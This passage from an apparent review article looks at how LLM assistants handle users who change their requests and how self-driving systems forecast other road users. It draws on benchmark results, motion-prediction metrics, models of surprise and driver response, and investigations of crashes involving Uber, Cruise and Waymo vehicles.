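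The delay before the first relevant tool use is the measure closest to a planner's detection delay, since an assistant can acknowledge a change without acting on it. But Rana and colleagues count an assistant as recovered if it acknowledges the change and doesn't transfer the customer to a person. In the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. Claude nevertheless had the highest task score, 69.9 percent against GPT-4o's 59.5 percent. The scripted customers often announced their changes, so the delays are in responding to fairly clear signals.

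An assistant that works in the background can store an outdated intent outside the conversation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, tested assistants that watch for something the user wants, such as a suitable car or house, and report when they find it. In the harder cases, the user changes the requirements after the first report, and the assistant must set a new reminder and report nothing more until it finds something that fits the new request. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 39 of 54 such cases correctly. A version of Qwen3-32B that Shi and colleagues had trained on similar simulated conversations handled 46.

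### Preferences that change without being restated

People don't always mention that a preference has changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six-month conversation histories for 360 simulated users, in which life events change what the users want from the assistant. One restaurant owner likes emotional support in the form of stories. After she decides to run for city council, she prefers step-by-step action plans but never says so. When she later asks for a confidence boost before a debate, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which tells her a story.

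A model that wrongly picks the reply based on the user's original preference has probably found that preference but failed to revise it, since a model that never found it should have no special reason to pick that reply. Each question has four wrong replies, so a model that erred at random would pick the outdated one in 25 percent of its errors. The 25 models tested picked it in 38 percent of their errors on average, and every model was above 25 percent. Better search wouldn't fix this mistake, because the last preference the user stated is the outdated one.

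Failure to revise seems to play a smaller role than Li and colleagues conclude when they call it the main bottleneck. The models averaged 28.9 percent accuracy on preferences that had never changed and 26.0 percent on preferences that had, so most of the difficulty was there before any change of mind. With shorter histories, the difference grew to 5.7 points, which supports their view that memory isn't the whole problem.

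The test is also hard for people. The majority of three human judges chose the intended reply on 56 to 64 percent of the questions they saw, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent. Ten of the 25 models tested scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, partly because they favored outdated replies. The selection of questions may have contributed. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, including two of the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history, so a model that made poor use of the history was likely to choose the same wrong replies.

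### Taking a passing remark for a change of mind

An assistant that revises its assumptions too readily would do badly with a user who thinks aloud. Suppose someone asks for a table at an Italian restaurant, then mentions craving sushi lately. Say that before the remark, there was a 5 percent chance that they had changed their mind about dinner. A person who has changed their mind makes such a remark 60 percent of the time, and a person who hasn't makes it 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a 39 percent probability that the user now wants sushi, which the assistant shouldn't ignore but which doesn't justify changing the booking.

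Tack and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues scripted only genuine corrections into their tests, so the scores reveal little about such false alarms. Laban and colleagues, however, found that models adjusted their answers too much to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. A model that gives the latest message too much weight may well treat a stray remark as a new instruction.

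*BeliefShift*, by Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), comes closer to testing both errors. It contains 2,400 simulated histories of users discussing health, politics, personal values and products over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions, the user changes their view because of new evidence. Others contain no new evidence and test whether the model nudges the user toward a different view. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models that adapted strongly to the user were prone to drift, while models that stuck closely to facts missed real changes of view. The model partly causes this drift, though, so it differs from misreading a remark about sushi.

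When a remark is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what the user meant. If booking the wrong restaurant is ten times as bad as asking the user a question, keeping the Italian booking is on average 3.9 times as bad as asking, so asking is better. The robot method BALI similarly compares its uncertainty with the burden of interrupting.

Assistants often fail to ask for clarification when they should. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests with missing details, false assumptions, ambiguous wording or an unclear goal. The assistants could ask for a detail, offer a choice or confirm a risky step. Their performance dropped by about 40 percent, and in 70 percent of cases they took a high-risk action when they should have clarified first.

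Asking also had mixed results. It helped assistants working in operating systems and databases, where they could inspect the system, but hurt those using outside services whose inner workings they couldn't see. Bao and colleagues attribute the harm to the extra conversation overloading the model. However, length alone did little harm in most of the controls run by Tack and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, so the content of the exchanges may matter more. These requests were faulty from the start, so asking about a possible change of mind might work differently.

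### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Software simulated the users in nearly all of these experiments, and it isn't clear whether that makes the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because real people misunderstand terms, get frustrated and sometimes want things that nobody can provide. The simulated users in Tack and colleagues' experiments mostly make one change at a time and introduce it with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that," while real users may change several things at once without announcing any of them.

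But a real user can also correct the assistant. Someone who sees results for New York will probably repeat that they want Brooklyn. Most of Tack and colleagues' users follow a script regardless of what the assistant says, so they don't object to a wrong answer or reply to a question. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize Laban and colleagues' simulated users for not correcting the model's false assumptions. The experiments may therefore overstate how often an attentive user would end up with the wrong result, and they provide little evidence of how much correcting that user would have to do.

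Errors in the scripts probably explain at most a few of the 34 to 45 percentage points that the eight models lost on hard conversations. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 simulated messages and found that 96 expressed the planned change faithfully. A separate check recovered the intended final request in 95 percent of the test tasks.

These scores will soon be out of date, since newer models have already replaced many of those tested. Between GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, accuracy in conversations where users changed their minds rose from 34 to 57 percent on web research and from 0 to 80 percent on software, but fell from 82.0 to 80.5 percent on grade-school math. Progress on harder tasks has therefore not automatically made models better at following a user who changes the question.

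## Predicting road users from recorded traffic

The users in most of the language-model experiments followed scripts, but traffic researchers can study real people. Cars fitted with sensors have recorded millions of everyday encounters between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The recordings show how each person moved, but not what they intended or when they changed their mind, so researchers mostly train and test models on the movements.

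### From tracks and a map to weighted paths

Automated driving systems often divide the work into stages. Perception software tracks nearby road users, a prediction model forecasts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path around them. Some newer systems learn the whole task at once. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) note in *Closing the Loop* that the staged design remains popular, partly because engineers find it easier to interpret and to check for safety.

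Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a prediction model built at the self-driving company Waymo. It works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the inputs. The model receives the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users over the past five seconds, the recent states of the traffic lights, and a map of the road.
2. Generate one future. The model predicts a short movement for each of eight road users, adds these movements to the history, and predicts the next ones, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. It continues until it has covered 11 seconds.
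3. Repeat. The model draws each movement at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so every run gives a different future. The main accuracy tests used 64.
4. Group. A clustering program reduces the 64 futures to 12 representative paths for each road user, each with a probability.

At the junction, some of the model's paths would keep the waiting car behind the line and others would take it onto the main road. The model doesn't explicitly represent "yield" or "go", but the planner can add up the probabilities of the paths that enter the main road.

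A forecast may omit a rare intention because the model didn't sample it. If the model gives the waiting car a 2 percent chance of pulling out, eight sampled futures have a 15 percent chance of including that outcome, and 64 have a 73 percent chance. Baniodeh and colleagues found that forecasts improved as they raised the number of samples from 8 to 1,024, although each model's gains eventually leveled off.

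### Why a fresh forecast can repeat an old mistake

In Waymo's simulations, the car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan before it forecasts and plans again. It may still keep a wrong assumption for some time, because successive forecasts aren't independent. The same model makes both, from five-second histories that share 98 percent of their content.

Suppose 99 out of 100 recorded drivers who crept toward a main road in a certain way went on to yield. A well-trained model then assigns a 1 percent chance of pulling out to any driver who creeps that way, including one who has already decided to go. The estimate stays at 1 percent until the car does something that yielding drivers rarely do. Using only a short history prevents the problem of the earlier junction planner, which needed ten contrary observations to cancel ten old ones. But it doesn't correct this mistake,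 which comes from what the model learned in training.

The model also doesn't normally check whether its last forecast was correct. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, the planner without a confidence estimate kept relying on poor forecasts until it was too late to stop.

Forecasts can also change too readily. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the predicted position for a given moment shifts between one forecast and the next. Two versions of a predictor called Autobot were the least consistent models in their tests. A planner that used only the most probable path drove worst with these two, probably because that path kept changing. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A rule that assumes everyone will keep the same speed and direction was far more consistent than any of the trained models, but its average error was more than twice as large as any of theirs.

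### How benchmarks score a forecast

The best-known public collections for training and testing these models are nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They consist of short recorded scenes with tracks of the road users and a map. A model sees the first part of a scene and predicts the rest. This is an open-loop test, because the forecast can't affect what happens. Another collection, nuPlan, has more than 1,300 hours of driving and a simulator in which a planner can drive through the recorded scenes. Waymo's own study used about 447,000 hours of recorded driving by human safety drivers.

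The most common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. Benchmarks usually let a model submit $K$ paths, often six, and count only the best:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{\,k}_t-y_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat y^{\,k}_t$ is the position on path $k$ at time $t$, $y_t$ is the actual position, and $T$ is the number of time steps. The final displacement error, minFDE, uses only the last time step. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the $K$ paths comes within a set distance of the actual position.

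Suppose the waiting car pulls out and has moved 1, 3 and 5 meters after one, two and three seconds. A predicted path of 1, 2 and 4 meters has errors of 0, 1 and 1 meters, for an average error of 0.67 meters and a final error of 1 meter. A prediction that the car stays still has errors of 1, 3 and 5 meters, for an average error of 3 meters and a final error of 5 meters.

Now suppose two models submit the same six paths. One is the path that pulls out, and the other five keep the car behind the line, each with an average error of about 3 meters. Model A ranks the true outcome last and model B ranks it first, but the usual scores are identical:

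| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to pulling out | 0.5% | 95% |
| Best-of-six average error | 0.67 m | 0.67 m |
| Best-of-six final error | 1 m | 1 m |
| Miss, with a limit of 2 m | No | No |
| Average error weighted by probability | 2.99 m | 0.78 m |

Because of this difference, the junction planner that held its speed only when the chance of "go" was below 1 percent would brake with model B and hold its speed with model A.

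Best-of-six scoring is meant to avoid penalizing a model for listing reasonable alternatives that didn't happen. The weighted error in the last row, which Baniodeh and colleagues also report, takes the probabilities into account but can reward overconfidence. If drivers in some situation yield 80 percent of the time, and confusing the two outcomes adds the same error in meters either way, a model gets the lowest expected error by giving yielding a probability of 100 percent. A score based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened doesn't reward this overconfidence, and Waymo's training uses such a score. Another common measure, mean average precision, scores turns, U-turns and other behaviors separately, so good results on cars going straight can't hide bad results on the rest.

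Averages also hide rare events such as a change of mind. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that most scenes in nuPlan and many similar datasets are fairly trivial, with cars stationary or moving at constant speed. If one scene in a thousand contained a change of mind, and a better model cut the error in that scene from 10 meters to 2, its average error across all scenes would fall by less than a centimeter. The top 20 entries on Waymo's public leaderboard are within 8 centimeters of each other. These competitions also ask for only one forecast per road user in each scene, so they can't measure how long a model takes to notice a change of mind.

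### Whether better scores bring better driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight prediction methods in a simulator where other road users could react to the car. They paired each method with two planners and rated the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. A method's average error on recorded scenes had no significant relationship with how well the car drove. When they measured the same kind of error during the simulated drives, the relationship was much stronger.

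They attribute most of this discrepancy to a "dynamics gap". A forecast changes what the car does, which changes what others do next. At the junction, the other driver responds to whether the car holds its speed or brakes, so a forecast of "yield" or "go" can help make itself come true, even though only one of the two can match a recording.

Tran and colleagues calculate that the dynamics gap explains 77.0 percent of the discrepancy with one planner and 70.3 percent with the other. With the first planner, scoring the best of several paths instead of a single path accounts for another 70 percent, so the percentages add up to well over 100 and can't be read as shares of a whole. The correlations are also based on only eight methods.

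The prediction method's speed also mattered, because the more sophisticated planner had to call it repeatedly and a slow method left less time to plan. When the simulator ran in real time, the simplest method scored best. It assumed constant velocity and took about a thousandth of a second. Its driving score was 0.753, compared with 0.616 for HiVT, a neural network that took 24 times as long. When the planner had 30 times as long to plan, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

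Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer models in 50 nuPlan scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, where the car had to interact with other road users. One planner used only the most probable path, and the other was a contingency planner, which keeps several plans open as Peters and colleagues' method does. The researchers also shrank each model to see whether size helped.

| Prediction method | Parameters (millions) | Best-of-six average error on recordings | At-fault collisions, single-path planner | At-fault collisions, contingency planner |
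|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | – | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 m | 10% | 4% |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model. Even with a perfect forecast, the single-path planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had the best overall driving score of the trained models, although it has 86 percent fewer parameters than MTR. Its advantage in collisions was only three scenes, which could easily be chance. The evidence that smaller models drive better is therefore weaker than the evidence that a few centimeters of accuracy don't matter. Large differences in accuracy did matter with the contingency planner, which scored lower overall with simple rules of motion than with any trained model.

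The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't respond to the car. The simulations therefore lacked the feedback that Tran and colleagues found so important.

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about open-loop scores. They trained 84 versions of the Waymo model, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and found that prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power. They then adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among replayed road users and simulated ones that could react. The number of failed drives also fell with more computing power, along a similar curve.

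They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. This is a reasonable explanation, but the definition of failure also helped produce the link. A drive failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions measure how closely the model imitates people, which is also what its training rewards, so the combined count doesn't show how much of the improvement was in safety.

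The findings are compatible if large improvements within one family of models carry over to driving, but small differences between models from different families don't. None of the three studies reports how quickly a system responds when another road user changes course.

The Waymo results also suggest a limit, since the improvement in prediction error was flattening as computing power grew. Baniodeh and colleagues say this may be because the model receives only limited information from the car's sensors. The inputs they list for other road users don't include turn signals or where a driver is looking.

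### Measuring surprise

A system can detect its own mistakes by comparing its forecasts with what it observes. *Bayesian surprise* and similar measures come from cognitive science, where researchers mostly used them in laboratory experiments. The Waymo paper *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applied them to traffic, using a prediction model to supply the expectations.

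Some measures compare an observation with an earlier forecast of that moment. The simplest is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It has two drawbacks. It is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs, and for a continuous quantity such as position, it depends on how finely the designer divides up the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose Residual Information, which compares the observation $x$ with the most likely outcome:

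$$R=\log\frac{\max_{x'}P(x')}{P(x)}$$

Other measures compare two beliefs about the same future moment, one from a second or two ago and one from now. Bayesian surprise measures how far the belief has moved:

$$D=\sum_m P_{\text{new}}(m)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(m)}{P_{\text{old}}(m)}$$

This measure also responds to unsurprising news. A highway driver whose turn signal is on may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Neither would be surprising, but learning which is true still changes the belief. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed another measure, Antithesis, to ignore such changes. It uses the same sum but includes only outcomes that were unlikely under the old belief and have since become more likely.

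The junction planner illustrates how the four measures behave. If its belief in "yield" is 0.95, it expects the waiting car to slow with probability 0.77.

| Measure (natural logarithms) | The car slows | The car fails to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.26 | 1.47 |
| Residual Information | 0 | 1.21 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Antithesis | 0 | 0.22 |

Comparing beliefs about the future can also give an earlier warning. If a fast car brakes at 8 meters per second squared, after a fifth of a second it is only 16 centimeters behind where it would have been without braking. If it keeps braking for another two seconds, it will be about 19 meters behind, so a forecast of its position changes long before its current position looks odd.

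Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, a car that suddenly cut in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise. Comparing the new belief with an older one gave a larger signal that began to rise earlier. Two events are too few to show how often the measures would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic. A vague forecast is also hard to contradict, so a system that is unsure what any road user will do will rarely register much surprise.

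### When a driver's response begins

Surprise can also help researchers measure how quickly people revise their assumptions. The traditional method measures the time between a stimulus, such as a brake light, and the driver's response. That works in a laboratory, but on the road it's often unclear what counts as the stimulus. Suppose a driver on the main road sees a car approaching from a side road six seconds before the two would meet. With two seconds left, the other car is still moving too fast to stop comfortably at the line. With one second left, the first driver brakes.

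Dinparastdjadid and colleagues argue that response time should be measured from when surprising evidence begins, which in this case gives one second. Measuring from when the driver first saw the other car gives five seconds and makes the driver look dangerously slow. For most of that time, the driver had nothing to respond to, because a car that is going to yield also approaches the junction.

Even with a better starting point, there is no single human reaction time. Evidence accumulation models explain this by assuming that a driver builds up evidence for a response until it reaches a boundary. In a common version, the accumulated evidence $D$ changes by

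$$dD=v\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where $v$ is the rate at which evidence arrives and the last term is random noise. If the boundary is 1 and evidence arrives at 2 units per second, the driver responds after about half a second. If a conflict develops gradually and evidence arrives at half a unit per second, the same driver takes about two seconds.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven compared accumulation with a rule under which road users respond as soon as a signal crosses a fixed threshold. Five favored accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favored the threshold. Two publications found that response times in real rear-end crashes and near-crashes depended on how quickly the situation became critical, as accumulation predicts, but neither fitted an accumulation model to those events.

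The 28 publications are not fully independent support, because 23 of them share at least one author with the review, and several of these share data. Only ten tested an accumulation model on data or conditions not used to fit it. Accumulation models also didn't always predict best; in one braking study, a statistical regression did better.

A standard reaction time fits head-on conflicts especially poorly. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response, in which timing depends on how soon the cars would meet, how uncertain the situation is and which escape routes are available. A driver who sees an oncoming car drift across the center line has reason to wait, because the car may drift back.

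### Drivers who expect the other car to return

In the driving simulator study *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) had an oncoming car unexpectedly steer toward the participant's lane at one of three angles. When the car crossed steeply, most participants escaped toward the opposite lane, and when it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder. At the middle angle, where the car headed straight for them, most crashed. The cars would have met after the same amount of time in all three cases, so Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to uncertainty about where the other car would go.

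*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that reproduces much of this behavior. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that agents act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane. At each moment, it measures how badly its current plan fits what it expects to happen. It adds up this mismatch, called surprise, over time and searches for a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.

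When the car ahead braked suddenly in one simulated run, the modeled driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise. Its car began to slow 0.2 seconds later. According to Bontje and colleagues, removing the accumulation step made the model respond much faster than people do.

In one run of the middle-angle scenario, the modeled driver replanned four times in 1.4 seconds and still crashed. At the first replan, it braked and steered slightly toward the shoulder, partly because it predicted that the oncoming car would return to its own lane. It kept predicting this in later replans, until there was no room left to escape. An automated system that forecasts ten times a second can also keep making new plans on much the same assumption.

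The limited number of plans the model could consider also contributed to its crashes. It crashed in 82.3 percent of middle-angle runs, but in only 51.6 percent when it could consider ten times as many plans. Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to fit this scenario and the one with the braking car. They then tested it without further changes on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection, and Bontje and colleagues report that it largely matched the human data there too. Nobody measured what the participants expected, so a persistent belief that the other car will return is a plausible but unproven explanation for their crashes.

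### Comparing automated systems with a model driver

Models of human timing can be used to judge whether an automated system is safe enough. UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of some automated driving systems in Europe, describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examined how competent and careful these models are in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. According to Bontje and colleagues' summary of that paper, a reference model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than human drivers did in real near misses. An automated system could therefore match such a benchmark and still respond later than people do.

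The comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than they are, because a near miss is an encounter in which somebody reacted in time. Still, Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them, and suggest making them reflect how urgent the situation is. A model can do that by accumulating evidence, but this doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. Bontje and colleagues review a 2017 accumulation model with hand-chosen settings that also braked later than real drivers in near-crashes.

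Waymo compares its automated driving system with NIEON, a surprise-based model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes to simulate how each would respond to another driver's dangerous action. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated car entered, the Waymo system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON reduced it by 84 percent, with the Waymo system doing better in every conflict. NIEON is a demanding benchmark because many real drivers are tired or distracted, but Waymo designed both the system and the benchmark, and 16 conflicts is a small sample.

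### What recordings can't show

A recording can't show how other people would have reacted if the car had done something else. For example, if a car on the main road held its speed and a driver waiting to pull out yielded, nobody can tell from the recording whether that driver would have gone had the car slowed down.

Collecting more recordings doesn't fully solve this, because drivers choose their actions in response to each other. For example, a dataset might contain 100 encounters at the junction. In 90 of them, the waiting driver is clearly yielding, so the car on the main road holds its speed. In the other ten, the waiting driver starts to pull out, so the car on the main road brakes. In this data, the waiting driver yielded every time the car on the main road held its speed. A model could fit all 100 encounters by learning that holding speed makes the waiting driver yield. A planner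 that relied on this model would hold its speed even when a driver was already pulling out in front of it.

Reactive simulators can also make this error. Some simulated road users in Baniodeh and colleagues' tests learned their behavior by imitation, so they may give way to an assertive car more readily than real drivers would.

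## Investigations of deployed systems that acted on wrong assumptions

When an automated driving system crashes on a public road, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what it assumed about the other road user and when contrary evidence arrived. In the United States, most of these accounts come through two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file when they find a defect. Recalling an automated driving system usually means updating its software, and the company has often done that before it files the report. Recall reports are usually much shorter than NTSB reports, and they are less independent because the company writes the description of the defect.

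### Uber, 2018: losing the history at each reclassification

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. According to the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is based on the car's own data, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but it never predicted that she would cross.

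The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its recorded movements and the typical goal of objects of that kind. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the typical goal was to follow the lane. If the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier movements. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

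| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
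| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, in its path |

The woman was partly in the car's lane four seconds after the system first detected her, and someone walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 5 meters in that time. The system measured this movement but kept discarding it. In Adams and MacKay's changepoint method, the estimated run length drops to zero when new observations conflict with old ones, but Uber's system reset whenever it gave the woman a new label, whether or not she had changed how she was moving. When a label did last for a moment, the system had very little history to use, which is probably why it assumed the typical goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would follow the lane.

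This was made worse because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't consider jaywalking.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, and only because the woman was already in the car's lane. Even then, it wrongly predicted that a bicycle would travel along that lane.

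Uber's self-driving system then waited another second before acting. Uber had programmed this delay into emergency braking so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the system calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

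By a rough estimate from the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 48 meters away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 meters to stop within the braking limits Uber had set, so a correct prediction then would have been early enough. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 meters away and needed almost 27 meters to stop at Uber's maximum braking. Braking as hard as the tires and road allowed would have stopped it in about 21 meters if the brakes had responded instantly.

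Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognized the danger. The car would have missed her in 17 of the simulations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked at a steady pace, so the results may be too favorable. They still suggest that the car could have avoided the crash, or made it much less severe, even if its prediction was wrong until the last moment.

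The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than the prediction failure. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Other contributing factors included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that Uber hadn't adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, such as its inability to predict the path of someone crossing between intersections.

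After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

### Cruise, 2023: trusting a prediction about something out of sight

Keeping old evidence for too long can also cause a crash. On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with a front and a rear section joined by a flexible connection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives Cruise's account of the sequence:

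1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, which could see both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus began to slow down.
4. The system assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car started to brake, too late to avoid the bus.

The car could still detect the rear section slowing, which was good evidence that the front section was slowing too, because the two are joined. Instead, the system used an outdated assumption about the front section, which it could no longer detect, to predict how the rear section would move.

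Allowing for a switch would have helped only if the system also used its observations of the visible section. With the junction planner's 2 percent switch rate, the system would still have put the probability that the hidden section was moving as before at almost 90 percent after three seconds. Two observations of the visible section slowing down, if each were as informative as the observations at the junction, would have lowered that probability to about 30 percent. So the larger fault was probably the weight the system gave to the hidden section.

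Cruise had introduced the faulty software about ten weeks earlier and reported no other collisions caused by it. Its recall report contains no timeline like the one for the Uber crash, so it isn't possible to tell how many seconds the car lost because of the wrong assumption.

### Waymo, 2023: a truck that didn't move the way it pointed

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

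NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Neither account states where the cars predicted the pickup would go. Most likely, the system had no hypothesis for a vehicle that travels in one direction while pointing in another, although it could also have had one and given it far too little weight.

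If so, there was plenty of evidence against the working assumption. If a planner expects a vehicle to move in the direction it points, but the vehicle is moving at 10 meters per second in a direction 10 degrees away from that, the forecast will be off by about 1.7 meters sideways after one second. The pickup kept the same angle throughout, so each new forecast would have been wrong in the same way. A running check of model confidence could have detected this pattern without any information about tow trucks, and the car could have kept farther away.

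The collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused minor damage and no injuries. Waymo describes the situation as exceptionally rare. The second collision isn't independent evidence against that, because both cars met the same pickup. It does show that cars running the same software make the same mistake, and that the first car's experience didn't help the second. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but probably not in exactly the same way.

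### Cruise in 2022 and Zoox in 2025: too much confidence in one outcome

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was doing about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car. The crash reportedly injured two people, according to the technology site Gizmodo.

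Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) defends the prediction as reasonable because the oncoming car was in a right-turn lane. It says Cruise's car faced two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. The police report found the other driver most at fault. But Cruise's report also acknowledges that the software may not have predicted the other car's path correctly or reacted to it sufficiently, and that the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

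The other car's speed was evidence against a right turn. A driver usually has to slow to about 15 miles per hour for a tight corner, which takes about 35 meters of firm braking from 40 miles per hour. If the other car was closer to the corner than that and hadn't slowed, it was probably going straight. Cruise's filing doesn't give the distance, so the car may have been too far away for its speed to be strong evidence.

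Cruise calls the other car's move a "sudden change of direction", which suggests that the driver changed plans. The driver may equally have intended to go straight from the start and used the empty lane to pass other traffic. An observer couldn't tell these apart until the car left the lane. It's also unclear whether the system assigned too low a probability to a driver going straight from the turn lane or didn't include that possibility at all. I think the first is more likely, since drivers do this often enough for any large collection of recorded traffic to include it.

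Braking was a poor choice if the system was uncertain what the other driver would do, because it protected the car from a driver turning right but left it stopped in the path of one going straight. A contingency planner would have looked for a movement acceptable in both cases, although there may not have been one once the car was in the intersection.

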